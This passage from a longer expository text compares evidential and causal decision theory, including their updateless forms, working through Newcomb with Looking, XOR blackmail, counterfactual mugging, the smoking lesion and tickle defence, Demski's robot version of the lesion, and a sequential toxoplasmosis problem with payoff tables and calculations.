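An ordinary EDT agent that takes both boxes after looking has a reason not to look. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it would pay for a blindfold, and they count this against EDT, since information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. The blindfold helps if the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, but not if it predicts only how the agent would respond to two full boxes.

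Everitt and colleagues analyze Newcomb with Looking, a problem of that second kind. Box B is opaque, but the agent may look inside before deciding which boxes to take. In their model, the box has a 50% chance of being full, and the agent's eventual choice matches the content 99% of the time. The evidential agent that conditions on its next act and the one that conditions on its whole remaining policy agreed about the contract in the previous section, but they value some policies here very differently.

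| Policy | Value given the next act | Value given the whole policy | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, one-box only if empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, one-box only if full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

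Both evidential agents know that they will two-box if they look, because once they have seen what is in the box, taking the second one simply adds $1,000. The agent that conditions on its whole policy treats looking as strong evidence that the box is empty, so it would give up as much as $979,000 to avoid looking. The other evidential agent doesn't treat looking as evidence about the box, so it expects $501,000 if it looks and would give up at most $489,000 to avoid looking. The causal agent expects $501,000 whether it looks or not, so it is indifferent.

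Given the whole policy, looking and then one-boxing is worth $990,000, the same as one-boxing without looking. Everitt and colleagues exclude the policy of looking and then one-boxing because their agents may only adopt policies that they will still want to follow at each later step. An updateless EDT agent doesn't have this restriction. If it ranks policies before looking, it is indifferent to looking and one-boxes either way. Everitt and colleagues call this combination the winning behaviour in the problem, although none of the three agents they compare achieves it. The aversion to information therefore comes from updating, and an evidential agent that chooses its policy early enough doesn't have it.

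The drawback is that the agent must one-box even when it can see that the box is empty. The last row of the table shows why. If an agent one-boxes only when the box is full, its choice will match the contents whether the predictor filled the box or left it empty. Its policy is then no evidence of a full box, and the policy's value falls to $500,500. In Drescher's version, a nearly identical policy was worth $990,010 because the predictor predicted only the agent's response to a full box. What an updateless agent should do when it sees an empty box therefore depends on which of its responses the predictor predicts.

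### XOR blackmail

Observation can also create a correlation that wasn't there before. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses a case from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, known as XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if the house is free of termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. The letter explains all this. "XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true, here "the house has termites" and "she will pay". Yudkowsky objects in the LessWrong article *termite dilemma* that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, and indeed the sender neither brought the termites nor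 threatens to do anything.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor never errs. If the homeowner's policy is to pay, the letter comes only when she has no termites, and her expected loss is

0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

If her policy is to refuse, the letter comes only when she does have termites, and her expected loss is

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Before the letter arrives, her policy is no evidence about termites, so P(termites | π) is 1% whether her policy is to pay or to refuse. Refusing saves $990, so both updateless theories recommend refusing.

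This remains true after the predictor has decided whether to send the letter, as long as she doesn't know the decision. Under updateless EDT, she still compares $10,990 with $10,000. Under updateless CDT, whether the letter is in the post is already settled, and a policy of paying costs her an extra $1,000 multiplied by her credence that it is coming. That might be $10 if she expects to refuse or $990 if she expects to pay, but updateless CDT never favours paying.

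Once she opens the letter, EDT switches from recommending that she refuse to recommending that she pay. Given that she received the letter and pays, she certainly has no termites and loses $1,000. Given that she received it and refuses, she certainly has termites and loses $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing, because paying won't remove any termites.

The correlation appears at this point because the letter depends on both the termites and her policy. Two independent facts often become correlated for someone who learns about their common effect. If a lamp lights whenever exactly one of two switches is on, the position of one switch gives no information about the other until one sees whether the lamp is lit. EDT did worse with transparent boxes because the observation removed a useful correlation, and it does worse here because the observation adds a useless one. Evaluating from before the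 observation avoids both problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave the version with a fallible predictor as an exercise. If the predictor is right about the agent's response 99% of the time, an agent who would pay receives the letter 98.02% of the time. Her expected loss is $10,980.20, which is still more than the $10,000 for an agent who would refuse. After the letter arrives, her chance of termites is about 1 in 9,800 given that she pays and exactly one half given that she refuses. Her expected loss is then about $1,102 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses, so she still pays under EDT.

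Soares and Levinstein prefer this case to the older smoking lesion problem, partly because the tickle defence doesn't work here even if the homeowner knows her own inclinations perfectly. If she is almost certain that she will pay, she is also almost certain that she has no termites, but refusing would still mean that she has them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent refuses only if it gives paying a probability of zero, in which case it can't consider paying at all.

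An evidential decision theorist can point out that letter recipients who pay lose much less than those who refuse. Imagine 1,000 homeowners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse. In the first group, 990 receive the letter and pay $1,000 each, while the other ten have termites and receive no letter. In the second group, only ten receive the letter, and all ten have termites. Both groups have ten infested houses, but the first loses $10.99 million in total and the second $10 million. Soares and Levinstein say that paying only changes when the letter is sent. An ordinary EDT agent would agree if asked early enough, and before the letter came it would spend up to $990 to bind itself to refuse.

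Updateless CDT refuses to pay at every point, but for different reasons. Before the prediction, the homeowner reasons that if she adopted the paying policy, the letter would come in different circumstances. Functional decision theory uses this same reasoning even after the letter arrives. A CDT homeowner who already has the letter thinks that if she paid, the letter would still have come, any termites would still be there, and she would be $1,000 poorer. If the house does have termites, she is imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that CDT reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

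In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski writes that for some time he considered XOR blackmail the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. He had already given up on the others. Newcomb's problem originally motivated CDT, but people in his circle now use it against CDT, and he thinks the traditional smoking lesion problem is badly posed. He then noticed that the XOR blackmail argument relies on an EDT agent that has updated on the letter. Since he wants an updateless theory anyway, the relevant comparison is between updateless EDT and updateless CDT, and both refuse to pay. He concludes that the case gives no reason to favour CDT.

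His conclusion holds for people who already accept updatelessness. Anyone who thinks an agent should act on its current beliefs still has the original argument against EDT. The conclusion also depends on there being a point before the letter from which the agent can evaluate its policy. On Demski's definition, an updateless agent that came into existence already knowing about the letter would pay if it used EDT and refuse if it used CDT.

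Updateless EDT's recommendation also depends on the agent's early beliefs. Suppose the homeowner thinks that people who refuse such demands also tend to neglect their houses. If the chance of termites is 1% given a policy of paying, updateless EDT will pay if the chance given a policy of refusing is only 0.099 percentage points higher. The standard version of XOR blackmail has no such correlation.

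### Counterfactual mugging

Unlike XOR blackmail, where the theories agree at every point before the letter, counterfactual mugging has an ex ante point from which they disagree, as the transparent boxes did. The forum post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* credits Vladimir Nesov with introducing the problem and describes the fierce argument that followed. In Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and asks for $100 because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega is completely honest and can work out what the agent would have done. Paying now has no effect other than losing the agent $100.

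Before Omega forecasts the agent's response and before the agent knows how the coin landed, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Both updateless theories pay.

Suppose instead that Omega has made its forecast but the agent still doesn't know how the coin landed. Let c be the agent's credence that Omega predicted payment. The causal value of refusing is 0.5 × c × $10,000. The causal value of paying is $50 less, because the agent can no longer influence the forecast on which the reward depends, so an updateless CDT agent refuses. Under updateless EDT, the policy is still conclusive evidence of the forecast, so the value of paying remains $4,950 and the value of refusing remains zero, and the agent pays. After the agent learns that the coin landed tails, paying loses $100 under either theory.

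| Ex ante point | Evidential value (pay / refuse) | Causal value (pay / refuse) | Which theory pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast and before seeing the coin | $4,950 / $0 | $4,950 / $0 | Both |
| After the forecast, before seeing the coin | $4,950 / $0 | $2,450 / $2,500 (c = 0.5) | EDT only |
| After seeing tails | −$100 / $0 | −$100 / $0 | Neither |

The coin may have landed years ago without affecting either theory's recommendation, as long as the agent doesn't know the result. The *Subjective Probability* post makes the related point that the two probabilities of 0.5 belong to someone who is hearing about the problem and hasn't yet heard how the coin landed.

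Reversing the order of events shows more exactly when updateless CDT pays. Suppose the agent learns on Monday that the coin landed tails, and Omega makes its forecast on Tuesday. On Monday night the agent's policy can still cause the forecast, but the forecast matters only if the coin landed heads, and the agent knows that it didn't. Updateless CDT and updateless EDT therefore both refuse if the policy is evaluated at that point. Updateless CDT pays only if the evaluation comes before both the forecast and the news about the coin, while updateless EDT pays as long as it comes before the news. So when the forecast precedes the news, only updateless EDT pays if the evaluation falls between them, and there is no evaluation point at which only updateless CDT pays.

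EDT can favor paying even if the predictor is imperfect. If Omega forecasts correctly with probability r whichever policy the agent has, a policy of paying is worth $5,000 × r − $50 and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − r). Paying is better whenever r is above 50.5%. These calculations treat money as utility, so an agent that badly needed its $100 might still refuse, even if it evaluated the policies from the earliest point.

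In Nesov's story the agent hears about the offer and the result of the toss in the same conversation, so it is never in the positions described in the first two rows of the table. Its ex ante point is either hypothetical or much earlier, before it had heard of Omega. From an earlier point, the advantage of paying is the same $4,950 multiplied by the chance of ever getting such an offer, unless the agent thinks it might also meet predictors who reward people for refusing. A later section discusses whether an agent that has already seen tails has reason to follow a policy chosen from such a point.

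### When a simulation might see the same thing

An agent that has seen the coin or the boxes may still not know whether it is the real agent or a simulation. Suppose Omega makes its forecast by simulating the agent being told "tails", and runs the simulation only if the coin lands heads. Then the simulation hears "tails" if the coin lands heads, and the real agent hears it if the coin lands tails. An agent that hears "tails" should therefore give each possibility a credence of one half. If it is the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. If it is the real agent, paying costs $100. The expected gain is again $4,950, so an agent following ordinary CDT pays even after hearing "tails". The argument works only if the simulation cares about the real agent's money, as in the opaque Newcomb problem.

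The same idea can lead ordinary EDT to refuse in XOR blackmail. Suppose the infallible predictor always simulates the homeowner reading the letter before deciding whether to send a real one. Some version of her then reads it whether or not the house has termites. If she is a halfer, reading the letter gives her no evidence about termites, so her credence in them stays at 1% whether she pays or refuses. Her expected loss is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so EDT refuses.

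A thirder gives more weight to situations in which more versions of her read the letter. Given that she pays, more versions read it when there are no termites, so her credence in termites falls to about 0.5%. Given that she refuses, more versions read it when there are termites, so her credence rises to about 2%. Her expected loss is then about $6,020 if she pays and $19,802 if she refuses, so EDT recommends paying. EDT must use the halfer's credences to agree with the ex ante ranking here, whereas in the opaque Newcomb problem CDT had to use the thirder's to agree with it in general.

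## The smoking lesion and the robots that do not know their own preferences

Most of the disagreements so far went away once the ex ante point was early enough. Treutlein's Coin Flip Creation was an exception, because a coin that nobody controls fixed both the agent's choice and the contents of the box. The smoking lesion is a better-known problem of the same kind. In the version given by the Alignment Forum article *Smoking Lesion*, smoking correlates with lung cancer only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. The agent would rather smoke than not, whether or not it gets cancer. (The article calls the problem needlessly confusing, since readers have to keep forgetting that real cigarettes cause cancer.)

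Suppose smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100, and people get cancer if and only if they have the lesion. The agent's credence that it has the lesion is 0.8 given that it smokes, 0.2 given that it abstains and 0.5 overall. The values are

Evid(smoke) = 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70

Evid(abstain) = −0.2 × 100 = −20

Caus(smoke) = 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40

Caus(abstain) = −0.5 × 100 = −50

EDT abstains and CDT smokes. The overall lesion probability of 0.5 assumes that the agent thinks it is equally likely to smoke or abstain. An agent almost sure that it will abstain puts the probability at about 0.2, which makes its causal values −10 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, so smoking is still better by 10. EDT abstains as long as the probability of the lesion is more than 10 percentage points higher given smoking than given abstaining.

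Most people side with CDT here. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist can ask why two-boxers end up poorer if they are so rational. That objection doesn't work in the lesion case. People with the lesion get cancer whichever theory they follow, and smokers are better off by 10 than nonsmokers with the same lesion status.

### When the lesion starts to influence the policy

Suppose the lesion develops by chance at age twenty, and the agent settles its policy at fifteen. Nothing about the agent at fifteen indicates whether it will get the lesion, so its credence in the lesion is 0.5 given either policy. The evidential values therefore equal the causal ones, and updateless EDT smokes.

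Moving to the earlier ex ante point changes both what the agent knows and which choice is being evaluated. The statistics come from people who decided after the lesion had begun to affect them, and choosing at fifteen is a different event from choosing at thirty. The lesion may still override the agent's policy later and make the agent smoke despite its plan to abstain. The agent's smoking would then be evidence of the lesion, but its earlier plan would not.

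When the lesion begins to affect deliberation matters more than when it appears. If it is present at birth but dormant until age twenty, a choice made at fifteen is just as uninformative as if the lesion had first appeared at twenty. If its influence grows gradually, updateless EDT recommends smoking when evaluated from any age at which the two conditional probabilities still differ by less than 10 percentage points.

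If the lesion is congenital and shapes the choice of policy from the start, no such age exists. Even an agent that chooses its policy in the first moment of its life does so under the lesion's influence, so updateless EDT compares −70 with −20 and abstains. Moving the evaluation to a hypothetical point before birth doesn't help, because beliefs held then would already include the correlation between the lesion and the agent's future policy. Letting the agent choose its own genes, as in the case of the predictor that reads DNA, would mean letting it choose whether to have the lesion.

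Updateless CDT smokes from all of these points, because adopting a policy never changes the chance of cancer.

### The tickle defence

The evidential verdict depends on the agent being unable to tell how the lesion is influencing it. Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence in the early 1980s, argued that a rational agent can always tell. Khan (2023) explains Eells's reasoning in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, using the example of a gene that causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes.

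Eells assumed that such a cause can influence what a rational person does only by giving her certain beliefs and desires, and that she knows this. Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle, let C be the presence of the gene and let A be the act of smoking. Then

P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)

Once her beliefs and desires are given, the gene makes no further difference to whether she smokes. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so it follows that

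P(C | T, A) = P(C | T, not A)

If she is certain of T, smoking tells her nothing about the gene, and EDT recommends smoking.

Suppose the lesion works by producing a craving. Half of all people have the craving, and 80% of them have the lesion, compared with 20% of everyone else. An agent that notices the craving assigns probability 0.8 to having the lesion, whether or not it smokes. On both theories, smoking then has an expected utility of −70 and abstaining −80.

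| Ex ante point | Evidential value (smoke / abstain) | Causal value (smoke / abstain) | Which theory smokes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesion can influence the choice | −40 / −50 | −40 / −50 | Both |
| After it influences the choice, cause unnoticed | −70 / −20 | −40 / −50 | CDT only |
| After noticing the craving | −70 / −80 | −70 / −80 | Both |

Updating on an observation makes EDT act better here, although it made EDT act worse in XOR blackmail. An updateless agent can choose well without the observation. If smoking is worth 10 only to people with the craving, the agent can compare "smoke if I have the craving" with "never smoke" before it knows whether it has the craving. The lesion affects what the agent will observe but not its policy for responding, so the chance of the lesion is 0.5 under either policy. On both theories, smoking only with the craving is worth −50 + 0.5 × 10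 = −45, and never smoking is worth −50.

The forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* reaches the same conclusion informally. Its author, who had been taught that the case refutes EDT, came to think that cancer correlates with enjoying smoking, and that people can know they enjoy it without lighting a cigarette. The post doesn't extend this defence to Newcomb's problem, where Omega predicts the act rather than the inclination, and it grants that an agent with poor introspection would still get evidence from smoking.

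According to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), David Lewis accepted the tickle defence for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since it requires an agent to weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that a fair comparison is between the best versions of both theories.

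Brian Skyrms raised a different difficulty, about how an agent learns about itself by deliberating. In his model, the agent becomes more confident that it will perform whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. The correlation between act and state fades as the agent approaches certainty about what it will do. Skyrms applied this model to Newcomb's problem, but it also applies to the smoking lesion. Let p be the agent's credence that it will smoke, and suppose for illustration that the probability of the lesion is 2.4 × p × (1 − p) higher given smoking than given abstaining. That difference is 0.6 when the agent is undecided (p = 0.5) and zero when it is certain either way.

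An undecided agent finds abstaining better, so p falls. As p falls, the correlation weakens, and when p reaches about 0.044, the difference is down to 0.1 and the two acts are worth the same. If p fell any further, smoking would look better and p would rise again, so the agent gets stuck at about 96% confidence that it will abstain. Only an agent that starts out more than about 96% confident that it will smoke ends up certain of smoking.

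Huttegger thinks a rational agent shouldn't stop there. The act still correlates with the state, so the agent can learn more by continuing to examine its own attitudes. He lets the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other during deliberation, even while the acts are tied. The agent may lean towards abstaining at first, but it comes to prefer smoking as the correlation shrinks, and deliberation ends in smoking (or, in the problem he models, in taking both boxes).

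Huttegger doesn't claim that this always happens. An agent may believe that hidden factors influence its choices and that no amount of reflection would reveal them, and he sees nothing obviously irrational in that belief. He says only that such an agent doesn't regard itself as acting with integrity, by which he means acting purely on its credences, its utilities and the decision rule it accepts. A congenital lesion that bypasses the agent's beliefs and desires would be a hidden factor of this kind, so his repair doesn't resolve the most difficult version of the case.

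Self-knowledge may also fail to reconcile the theories in other problems. Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, where Death waits for Tereza in whichever city he predicts she will be. She can stay in Damascus or pay 1 to flee to Aleppo, and survival is worth 10. As soon as a causal agent leans towards one city, the other looks safer. If the predictor is 99% accurate, some versions of CDT recommend fleeing with probability 0.474. The evidential agent starts with a credence of 0.01 that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and 0.99 given that she flees. If these credences converge on their average of 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she ends up certain to stay. Her deliberation would have to follow a very particular path to reach 0.474.

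### The charge that the case is ill-posed

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski raises a more basic objection to the traditional problem, which assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke. An EDT agent that believes the statistics will abstain whether or not it has the lesion, so the statistics can't be true of EDT agents. If the agent realises this, smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion, and the agent may as well smoke.

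A defender can reply that EDT only needs the agent's credences, wherever they come from, and that an agent unsure how its own choices come about could reasonably have credences of 0.8 and 0.2. This justifies the arithmetic, but it doesn't explain how a lesion could affect the choices of an agent that maximises evidential expected utility without changing anything the agent can take into account. A comment on *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* poses this as a dilemma. If the lesion doesn't affect reasoning, then deciding to smoke after reasoning about it doesn't correlate with cancer. If it does affect reasoning, the agent may be unable to carry out some of the strategies it is meant to choose between, and the question has no clear meaning.

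Demski agrees that the old problem is broken and tries to build a version that works. In his version, the lesion is a preference. It affects the choice in the ordinary way, through the utilities the agent maximises, but the agent doesn't know which preference it has.

### Demski's robots

Each robot in Demski's problem has an epistemic module and a decision module. The epistemic module contains the robot's beliefs about the world, which are a probability distribution for an EDT robot and also include causal beliefs for a CDT robot. The decision module uses these beliefs and the robot's utility function to calculate the value of each act. The epistemic module has no information about the utility function or the decision module's calculations. The robot therefore acts on its preferences without knowing what they are and can learn about them only from its actions, which rules out the tickle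 defence.

A factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and non-smoke-lovers value it at −1 because it costs something to obtain. Both types value their own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all of this, but they haven't seen the list.

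| Robot and act | Value if the hunter kills it | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |

Smoke-lovers never survive. The +10 and the 0 in their rows still matter because a smoke-lover's epistemic module assigns a substantial probability to the robot being the other type.

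Demski also has the robots explore, each smoking at random with some small probability ε, so that probabilities conditional on smoking are well defined. If EDT smoke-lovers smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence of type. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it would want to smoke. If all smoke-lovers smoked, death would be almost certain given smoking and survival almost certain given abstaining, so a smoke-lover would want to abstain. The stable outcome is the smoking rate between these extremes that leaves smoke-lovers indifferent.

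That rate is 1.5ε. With ε at 1% and 10,000 robots of each type, 150 smoke-lovers and 100 non-smoke-lovers smoke, so a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover. Smoking is worth 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50 to a smoke-lover. A robot that abstains has about a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so abstaining is worth about −50 as well. Non-smoke-lovers value smoking at −61 and smoke only when they explore. Demski suggests that a little noise in the robots' calculations would keep smoke-lovers smoking at this rate.

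A reader worked out the general case in the comments. If a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers, and n is below 0.9, they smoke at a rate of kε, where

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

This gives k = 1.5 for n = 0.5 and k = 2.25 for n = 0.1 or n = 0.8, and k grows without limit as n approaches 0.9. Above 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke with probability 10 − 9/n (about 53% at n = 0.95), however small ε is, because a robot that is almost certainly doomed anyway has little to lose by finding out. The reader ran a short simulation that agreed with both formulas.

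CDT smoke-lovers always smoke, because smoking adds 10 whether or not the hunter is coming. The hunter kills the same robots under either theory, but CDT smoke-lovers end up with −90 and nearly all EDT smoke-lovers with −100. Demski regards this as a mistake on EDT's part. The robots make it with correct statistics about robots like themselves, so the charge of incoherence made against the old lesion case doesn't apply here.

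### Why an earlier ex ante point does not help the robots

Demski says that updateless reasoning changes nothing here, because a robot wouldn't benefit from choosing as if it knew less. In XOR blackmail, the homeowner could evaluate her policies as if she hadn't read the letter. The robots don't know their type, and they have no observation that they could set aside in the same way.

A robot also cannot go back to a time when its type had no influence on its choice, because it has its utility function from the moment it exists. Smoke-lovers would be more likely than others to choose a smoking policy, so choosing one would be evidence of being a smoke-lover, which would lead to the same balance at 1.5ε. Updateless EDT and updateless CDT disagree at the first moment of the robot's life.

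A builder who hadn't yet decided which robots would love smoking might prefer to let the smoke-lovers smoke. If the builder scored each robot's outcome by that robot's own preferences, this would raise the average from −50 to −45. But that ranking uses both utility functions, and each robot has only ever had one.

Demski admits that the robots are badly designed and says he would prefer an example that didn't depend on this. He still thinks the design is a plausible extrapolation of AI systems at the time he wrote, and a reasonable model of how little people know about their own values. The remedy might be to avoid building agents that don't know their own utility functions, in which case nobody would need CDT for this purpose. He leaves open whether some forms of self-ignorance are harder to avoid.

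A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* questioned Demski's claim about updatelessness. The commenter agreed with Demski if a policy has to be a self-contained program. But if the robot could adopt a program that consults its real utility function when it acts, the commenter expected an equilibrium in which both types of robot rewrite themselves as CDT agents with access to that function. Smoke-lovers would then smoke and the others wouldn't.

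The reply was that non-smoke-lovers have no reason to rewrite themselves. A non-smoke-lover doesn't know its own type, so it thinks there is an even chance that its rewritten self would like smoking and would smoke, which it values at −1. It therefore values rewriting itself at −50.5 and abstaining at −50. It would rather hard-code "dislikes smoking" into the new program, but doing that would be evidence about its type. The commenter conceded the point. If only smoke-lovers gain from consulting the utility function, then wanting to consult it is evidence of being a smoke-lover, and the original problem comes back one step earlier.

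The dispute is about what a policy can take as input. In the craving example, the agent could condition its act on the craving, and the same policy was best under both theories. The same would be true for a robot that could read its own utility function as an ordinary observation.

### A payoff table on which CDT does worse

Another commenter argued that the robots' ignorance can be used against CDT just as easily. In this version, robots don't mind dying. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy but later makes it terribly ill, so smoking is worthwhile only for a smoke-lover that dies before falling ill. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot. Smoking is worth +10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter kills, −90 to a smoke-lover that survives, and −100 to a non-smoke-lover whether or not it is killed.

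With even odds on its type, a CDT smoke-lover calculates

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

and abstains. It would smoke only if it were more than 90% sure of being a smoke-lover. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that non-smoke-lovers never have a reason to smoke, so a robot that chooses to smoke is almost certainly a smoke-lover and will be killed before it falls ill. It values smoking at about +10, smokes, and gets the 10. Ranking policies from the robot's first moment changes neither result.

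A third commenter defended CDT by retelling the problem. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, and nobody knows which kind they are. A magic sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, which good people value at +10 and evil people at 0. It gives an evil person an unbearable lifelong itch, which everyone values at −100. The numbers match those for the robots, apart from one entry for non-smoke-lovers that the commenter thought should have been 0. Someone who is secretly good, but believes that most people are evil, seems right to leave the sword alone. She could infer that she is good if she felt warm when she imagined wielding it, but the problem includes no such feeling.

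The retelling makes CDT's caution look sensible, but the evidence that EDT uses is still there. An evil person never expects to gain from the sword, so if people maximise expected utility, only good people choose to take it. If acting on that inference is cheating, the robots in Demski's original problem cheat too, because in both versions the EDT robot infers its type from its act. It loses 10 by doing so in Demski's version and gains 10 in this one.

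The commenter who changed the payoffs traced both failures to the robots' arithmetic. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is a non-smoke-lover, but then evaluates the outcome with a smoke-lover's utilities. If each robot evaluated each possibility with the utilities of the type it would be in that case, all the robots would do the same calculation, and a robot's choice would no longer be evidence of its type. On Demski's payoffs, smoking would then be worth −45.5 and abstaining −50, so all the robots would smoke, including those that dislike it. On the altered payoffs, smoking would be worth −45 and none of them would smoke. In each version, though, one type gives up some utility.

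Demski wanted a rule that uses the evidence an act provides without treating the act as a way to control one's preferences. He sketched one, which he called somewhat contrived. For each act, the agent updates on having chosen it, then calculates how much better it does than if it had switched to the other act. In his own problem, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking. He thought the rule would also make a smoke-lover smoke with the altered payoffs, but the commenter pointed out an error, which Demski acknowledged. If at most half of the abstaining robots are smoke-lovers, the gain from abstaining is at least 40 with those payoffs, compared with 10 for smoking.

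### Whether self-knowledge makes the two theories coincide

The most general claim in the comments on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* is that updateless EDT and updateless CDT are the same for any agent with access to its own internal states just before it starts calculating. On a suitable causal graph, only those states have arrows into the output of the decision theory, and the do-operator cuts those arrows. If the agent already knows the states, the output gives it no further evidence about them or about anything else they influence, so cutting the arrows has no effect, and conditional and causal probabilities are equal.

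This is the tickle defence without its assumption that the relevant states are beliefs and desires. The restriction to updateless agents matters because self-knowledge doesn't help the homeowner in XOR blackmail once she has read the letter. Another limit is that an agent with full knowledge of its inputs and algorithm could work out what it will do. Its other policies would then have no evidential value to compare, unless it sometimes explores or hasn't yet done the calculation.

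Someone replied that the claim was plausible but not obvious, since nobody has a good account of what causal graphs look like when the uncertainty is about logical facts. The claim's proposer answered that any graph with arrows into the output from something other than the inputs must be wrong. Self-knowledge would then make the theories agree, but it would leave open what depends on the output, and therefore which choice they agree on. In Newcomb's problem, a self-aware agent takes both boxes on either theory if the prediction depends only on the agent's earlier states, and takes one box if the prediction depends on the output itself.

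The same commenter offered an example in which the two theories were supposed to come apart without such an odd design. An agent may undertake a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. Not trying is worth 0. The agent thinks success and failure equally likely, but for a cost of 10 it can run a computation that will move the probability of success to either 1% or 99%. It will then try only if the answer is 99%. Running the computation is worth

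0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5

Trying without it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450, so CDT runs the computation.

The commenter thought that EDT wouldn't always compute first. If the agent normally computes first, it tries only when the answer is 99%. Trying would therefore be evidence that the answer is 99%, which would give it an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so the agent would try without computing.

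The reply was that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including the fact that it hasn't run the computation. Attempts that follow a favourable answer are irrelevant to an agent that has no answer yet. Only the attempts it makes blindly when exploring are relevant, and those are worth −450 on average. An EDT agent therefore always runs the computation except when it explores. The commenter agreed that the example had confused performing an act with performing a computation, but still thought it gave a fair idea of how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT differ.

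## The parasite test and the rain example: what an evidential agent conditions on

The dispute about the mission concerned what an EDT agent conditions on when it considers a single act. An agent that makes several choices in a row must also decide whether to condition on its later acts. Evidential theorists can answer this in more than one way, so "EDT with policies" refers to several theories that give different advice.

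### The next act or the whole policy

Everitt and colleagues compared two evidential agents in Newcomb with Looking. The agents differ in how they predict the next observation e from the history h of past acts and observations. The act-based agent uses P(e | h, a), where a is the act it is about to take. The policy-based agent uses P(e | h, π), where π specifies all its remaining acts, including acts for circumstances that may never arise. When only one choice is left, the two agents are the same.

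To condition on a policy π, the agent needs an event that counts as having that policy. Everitt and colleagues use the set of histories consistent with π, in which every act is the one that π prescribes at that point. The agent's model assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts, as it does to the weather, and no act may have probability zero.

For causal agents the distinction disappears, as it did in the opaque Newcomb problem. The reason for this result, the paper's Proposition 7, lies in how each agent treats the hidden state s behind its acts and observations. A policy-based evidential agent gives s the probability P(s | h, π), which is proportional to

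P(s | h) × P(the agent's remaining acts fit π | s, h)

The second factor is large for states that tend to produce the planned acts, so the plan is evidence about the state. The do-operator deletes that factor. What remains are the probabilities of the later observations, and these add up to 1 when the agent sums over everything it might see. The causal prediction is therefore

P(e | h, do(π)) = Σ P(s | h) · P(e | s, h, a)

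Only the next act a appears on the right, so it makes no difference whether the agent intervenes on that act alone or on all its remaining acts.

Past acts are still evidence for all three agents, because they are part of h. A causal agent that has just done something typical of infected people will then think it is more likely to be infected. But it doesn't count the act as evidence while deciding whether to do it.

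Proposition 7 doesn't make updateless CDT the same as ordinary CDT. In this model, a policy is only a list of acts, and nothing responds to the list before the agent starts to act on it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give the policy its own node, with an arrow to the act and, in Newcomb's problem, another to the prediction. The causal distinction between acts and policies returns when something other than the agent's own acts depends on the policy.

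### Sequential toxoplasmosis

Everitt and colleagues distinguish their two evidential agents using a longer version of the lesion problem, in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. It first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes any parasite. If it skips the doctor and is healthy, it will meet a kitten. If it skips the doctor and is infected, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise simply falls ill. Petting the kitten adds 1 to the agent's utility, and an untreated parasite subtracts 10. According to the agent's model of itself, it would pet a kitten with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy. Its decision about the doctor is not evidence about whether it is infected.

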